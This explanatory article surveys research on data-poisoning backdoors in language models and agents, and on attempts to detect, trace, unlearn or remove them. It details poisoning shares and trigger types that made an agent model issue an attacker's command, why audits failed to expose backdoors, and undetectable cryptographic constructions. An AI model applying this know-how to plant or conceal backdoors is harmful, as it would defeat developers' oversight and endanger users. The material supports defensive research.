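| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the everyday trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command about half the time on a single try. The rare string was much weaker, and its successes were concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt had had the same 1.8% chance per try, about 44% would have succeeded at least once, but only 10.5% did.

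Each figure is an average of three training runs, which differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the everyday trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger, probably because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. With the everyday trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, and the two later stages barely changed it. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models did about as well on them as clean ones. Without the trigger, the finished models produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

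The evidence at lower poison shares is weak because it comes from single runs. With the rare string, the 32-try rate for the largest model was 20.0% in one run at the full 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly higher rate at the lowest share to chance. At that share, only 0.07% of single tries succeeded. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished models never produced the command. So 250 documents, which were enough to make a model write gibberish, were too few for this more complicated behaviour, at least in these runs.

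Earlier work had shown that backdoors can survive clean training when the attacker has more access. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors persisted through safety training. Their method required access to the model's fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues' attacker only needs to post text on the web, provided that enough of the posts get into the corpus.

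### Planted preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues got a very different result when they planted preferences instead of a triggered command. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short comments that favoured one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. They measured the preference by how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped.

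The next table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison added to this figure, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

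Before fine-tuning, the poison had about the same effect on models of every size. After fine-tuning, most of that effect was gone in the two largest models, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments the backdoor was strongest in the largest model.

The 32-try measure does not explain the difference, since Hu and colleagues' single-try rates also rise with size. A more likely reason is that ordinary answers may weaken a model's general preference, as with diluted Phantom Transfer data, but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

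The form of the poison probably matters too. Hu and colleagues used very varied documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When they used imitation conversations instead, the largest model's 32-try rate with the everyday trigger was only 3.2% after post-training. Graf and colleagues' poison was closer to these conversations and repeated the same 40 short questions and answers for each pair of rivals. But even the weaker version of Hu and colleagues' attack worked best in the largest model, so the form of the poison can't fully explain why the two trends run in opposite directions.

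The fine-tuning data also differed. Half of Hu and colleagues' main fine-tuning set taught terminal work, the skill the backdoor needed. Graf and colleagues' chat data may have taught the models to give balanced answers, and larger models may have generalised this behaviour more widely. Neither team varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would plant the same preference with and without a trigger in models of several sizes, then give them all the same fine-tuning.

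### Questioning a suspect model

A developer who can't rely on post-training to remove a backdoor needs a way to detect one. Draganov and colleagues audited Phantom Transfer models that simply favoured Ronald Reagan and others with the backdoor that linked Reagan to Catholicism.

In the simplest audit, each model answered questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" and GPT-5 judged whether something was off. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged that something was.

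| Model | Preference without a trigger | Preference with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3, for comparison | 30% | 10% |

The questions clearly exposed only one of the backdoored models, Gemma-3, which is unsurprising because they did not mention Reagan. Even when the judge flagged a problem in a backdoored model, it never identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, so a developer would not have known what to fix.

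More elaborate audits did no better. In Petri, an automated tool, one language model interrogates another and a third scores the conversation. It gave the poisoned models without a trigger 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model 6.4. The researchers also started the models' answers for them with openings such as "My loyalty is to", which is possible only where users can write the start of the answer. This method gave a suspicious result every time for the OLMo-2 model without a trigger, but only 10% of the time for the backdoored OLMo-2 model, less often than for the clean Gemma-3 model.

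### Searching for the trigger

A developer can use a program to search for the trigger instead of trying to find it by asking the model questions. This is called trigger inversion. The program repeatedly adjusts a piece of text to make the model more likely to give a suspicious response, and the final text may contain the trigger or something close to it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested whether this can reveal the full rule that activates a backdoor. Finding one trigger is not enough if many others work. For instance, Hu and colleagues' everyday trigger worked as well with file paths that did not appear in the poisoned examples as with those that did, so blocking a few known paths would not have helped.

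Kaneko planted backdoors that activated only when a prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko used an existing scanner, Piccolo, to find prompts likely to set off the backdoor, and checked the poisoned model's responses to see which of them did. Kaneko then trained a second model on these examples to recognise triggers, aiming for at least 95% accuracy.

When the rule involved one or two strings, this took no more examples than training on correct labels did. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

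The scanner also had the advantage of being given the exact response the backdoor produced, so it could search for text that made this response likely. A real developer would usually have to guess the response as well as the trigger. Kaneko notes that each existing scanner looks for a specific class of trigger, so a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

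If a user or tester happens to find the bad behaviour, the developer can look for the training examples that caused it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can do this from a single affected test case. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the model. Retraining without the examples it identified removed several kinds of poisoning on several datasets, and the method outperformed five existing ways of detecting poison.

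The computation required depends mainly on the size of the training set. A full search calculates the gradient of every training example at least once, as training does, so one search takes about as much computation as one pass of training. If a developer pretrained a model in a single pass, tracing one behaviour through the whole corpus and then retraining would take about twice as much computation as the original run. Hu and colleagues' largest model took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 graphics processors, but a leading developer's model takes far more computation. The same search through a small fine-tuning set would be practical.

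A developer who knows the trigger can narrow the search to documents that contain it, but this misses poisoned documents that use a related phrase instead. Deng and colleagues found that influence estimates can be unreliable for language models, so the search may also identify the wrong examples.

### Unlearning known poison

Machine unlearning tries to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Most methods try to approximate the result of retraining from scratch without those examples, but with less computation. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy laws that let people ask for their data to be deleted.

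Machine unlearning methods perform poorly on poison even when the developer has found all of it. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight leading methods on image classifiers and language models, giving each method the complete list of poisoned examples. The attacks included backdoors, attacks on single inputs and attacks on overall accuracy. No method removed the effects of every attack, even with a fairly large computing budget.

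They also devised a test that can reveal leftover influence when the model's behaviour looks normal. They added a different pattern of random noise, ξ, to each of some training images and kept a record of it. If g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the original image, and s is the size of the noise, the score for that image is

(g · ξ) / (s‖g‖)

For a model that never trained on the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, so the scores average about 0. Training on the noisy images raises the average. Perfect unlearning would bring it back to 0, but none of the methods did so reliably.

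*MUBox* (2025) reports slightly better results for wrong labels. Several methods worked fairly well on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with 2,500 or 5,000 wrong labels, though one of them preserved the model's accuracy only with 2,500. The results were too inconsistent to show which method a developer should choose for a new attack.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "unlearning", argues that poisoned data provides an especially informative test of unlearning. A model can learn not to repeat a text while the text still influences its behaviour. If the poison planted a specific behaviour, researchers can see whether its influence remains by checking for that behaviour.

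### When some of the poison is still missing

Developers will usually find only part of the poison. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested unlearning methods for this situation on image classifiers. In the main test on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images contained a small white patch and had the wrong label. The researchers gave each method a random sample of between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

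Retraining from scratch without the identified images did not weaken the backdoor until the developer had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain in the training set, which can be enough to install the backdoor again. Retraining therefore depends on high recall, just as filtering does.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. For each parameter, it measures how strongly the loss on the known poison depends on that parameter and divides this by the same measure for the rest of the data. It then shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios. For the backdoor, a few parameters had ratios of around 800, so shrinking them disabled the response to the patch, including what the model had learned from undiscovered examples. Methods that reserve removable parameters before training try to separate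 unwanted behaviour from the rest of the model in a similar way.

Dampening lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Potion* (2024), which also addresses partly identified poison, describes this loss as "severe model degradation". The method failed completely when the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. No ratio reached 200 in that test, which suggests that the damage was spread across many parameters.

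Another method, Scrub, pushes the model away from its current answers on examples known to be poisoned. It did much better on medical scans with only two labels, where moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one. Anti-backdoor learning similarly trains the model against a small set of suspected examples.

These results depend on the known poison being a random sample of all the poison. If an attacker planted several unrelated backdoors, finding examples of one would reveal nothing about the others. Goel and colleagues did not test language models or attackers who plan for unlearning.

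### Backdoors that nobody can detect

All these repairs require someone to notice the bad behaviour or some of the poison first, which is sometimes impossible. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no practical test can distinguish certain backdoored models from clean ones, unless the tester can break standard cryptography.

One type of backdoor uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. The attacker edits a model so that it checks each input for a signature hidden in small details and gives the attacker's chosen answer when it finds one. Without the secret key, a tester could try inputs for years without finding a trigger.

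The tester might still find the check by examining the parameters. A second construction, for a simple kind of network, prevents this by tampering with the random numbers used in an otherwise unmodified training program.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the danger with the example of a tax office that pays a company to build a fraud detector. The company could build it so that a tiny change to the way an address is written makes any return look honest, then sell that trick to tax evaders.

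In these constructions the attacker controls the training or edits the model, which someone who only plants data can't do. Kaneko proved that an attacker who relies on the labels of poisoned data can't get the same protection. Suppose that training on m examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, produces a model that responds correctly to new triggers. A developer with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training program and get a model that recognises triggers as well as the attacker's does. The attacker therefore can't use labelled data to teach a rule that is too hard for such a developer to learn.

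Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the developer's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule was a secret calculation involving all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of the lists they had trained on, but neither the attacker's models nor the developer's did better than guessing on new lists.

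The proof does not show how developers can get the examples, and developers may need as many as the attacker used. It also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this method to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to recover.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to remove even a backdoor that can't be detected. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose working out the answer to a question from the model's responses to random questions, instead of asking the original question, which the attacker may have corrupted.

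Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and an attacker has corrupted its answer to 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 57, asks for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57, and gets 77 and 73 (−27 modulo 100). The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50, the correct answer, without asking for 20 + 30. The program may also answer some of these random questions incorrectly, so the user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

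The same approach works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the correct rule is 2x + 10 and the attacker has corrupted the prediction at x = 5. The model's predictions at x = 20 and x = 30 are 50 and 70. The line through these points gives 20 at x = 5, which is correct. If the model has many input variables instead of one, the method picks random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, repeats the calculation and takes the median.

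Randomised smoothing, an older technique, averages the model's answers at points close to the input. This doesn't protect against a backdoor, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers at all the points near a chosen input without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the developer can check on a modest random sample. It also requires the correct answers to follow a suitably simple pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The pattern must hold in the world itself, and the attacker must not be able to change it. The developer also needs to know how inputs are distributed to choose the random questions.

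Small errors can also grow. In the straight-line example, errors of 1 in the two predictions can cause an error of up to 4 in the result. For a linear function with n inputs, the basic method guarantees only that errors grow by a factor of at most 20n, which is 200,000 for 10,000 inputs. An improved version reduces this growth, but only if the errors in the real-world data are not malicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and nobody has a comparably simple description of the correct next word in a text or the right command for an agent to run. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what a deployed model may do, for example by isolating it from important systems and requiring human approval for risky commands.
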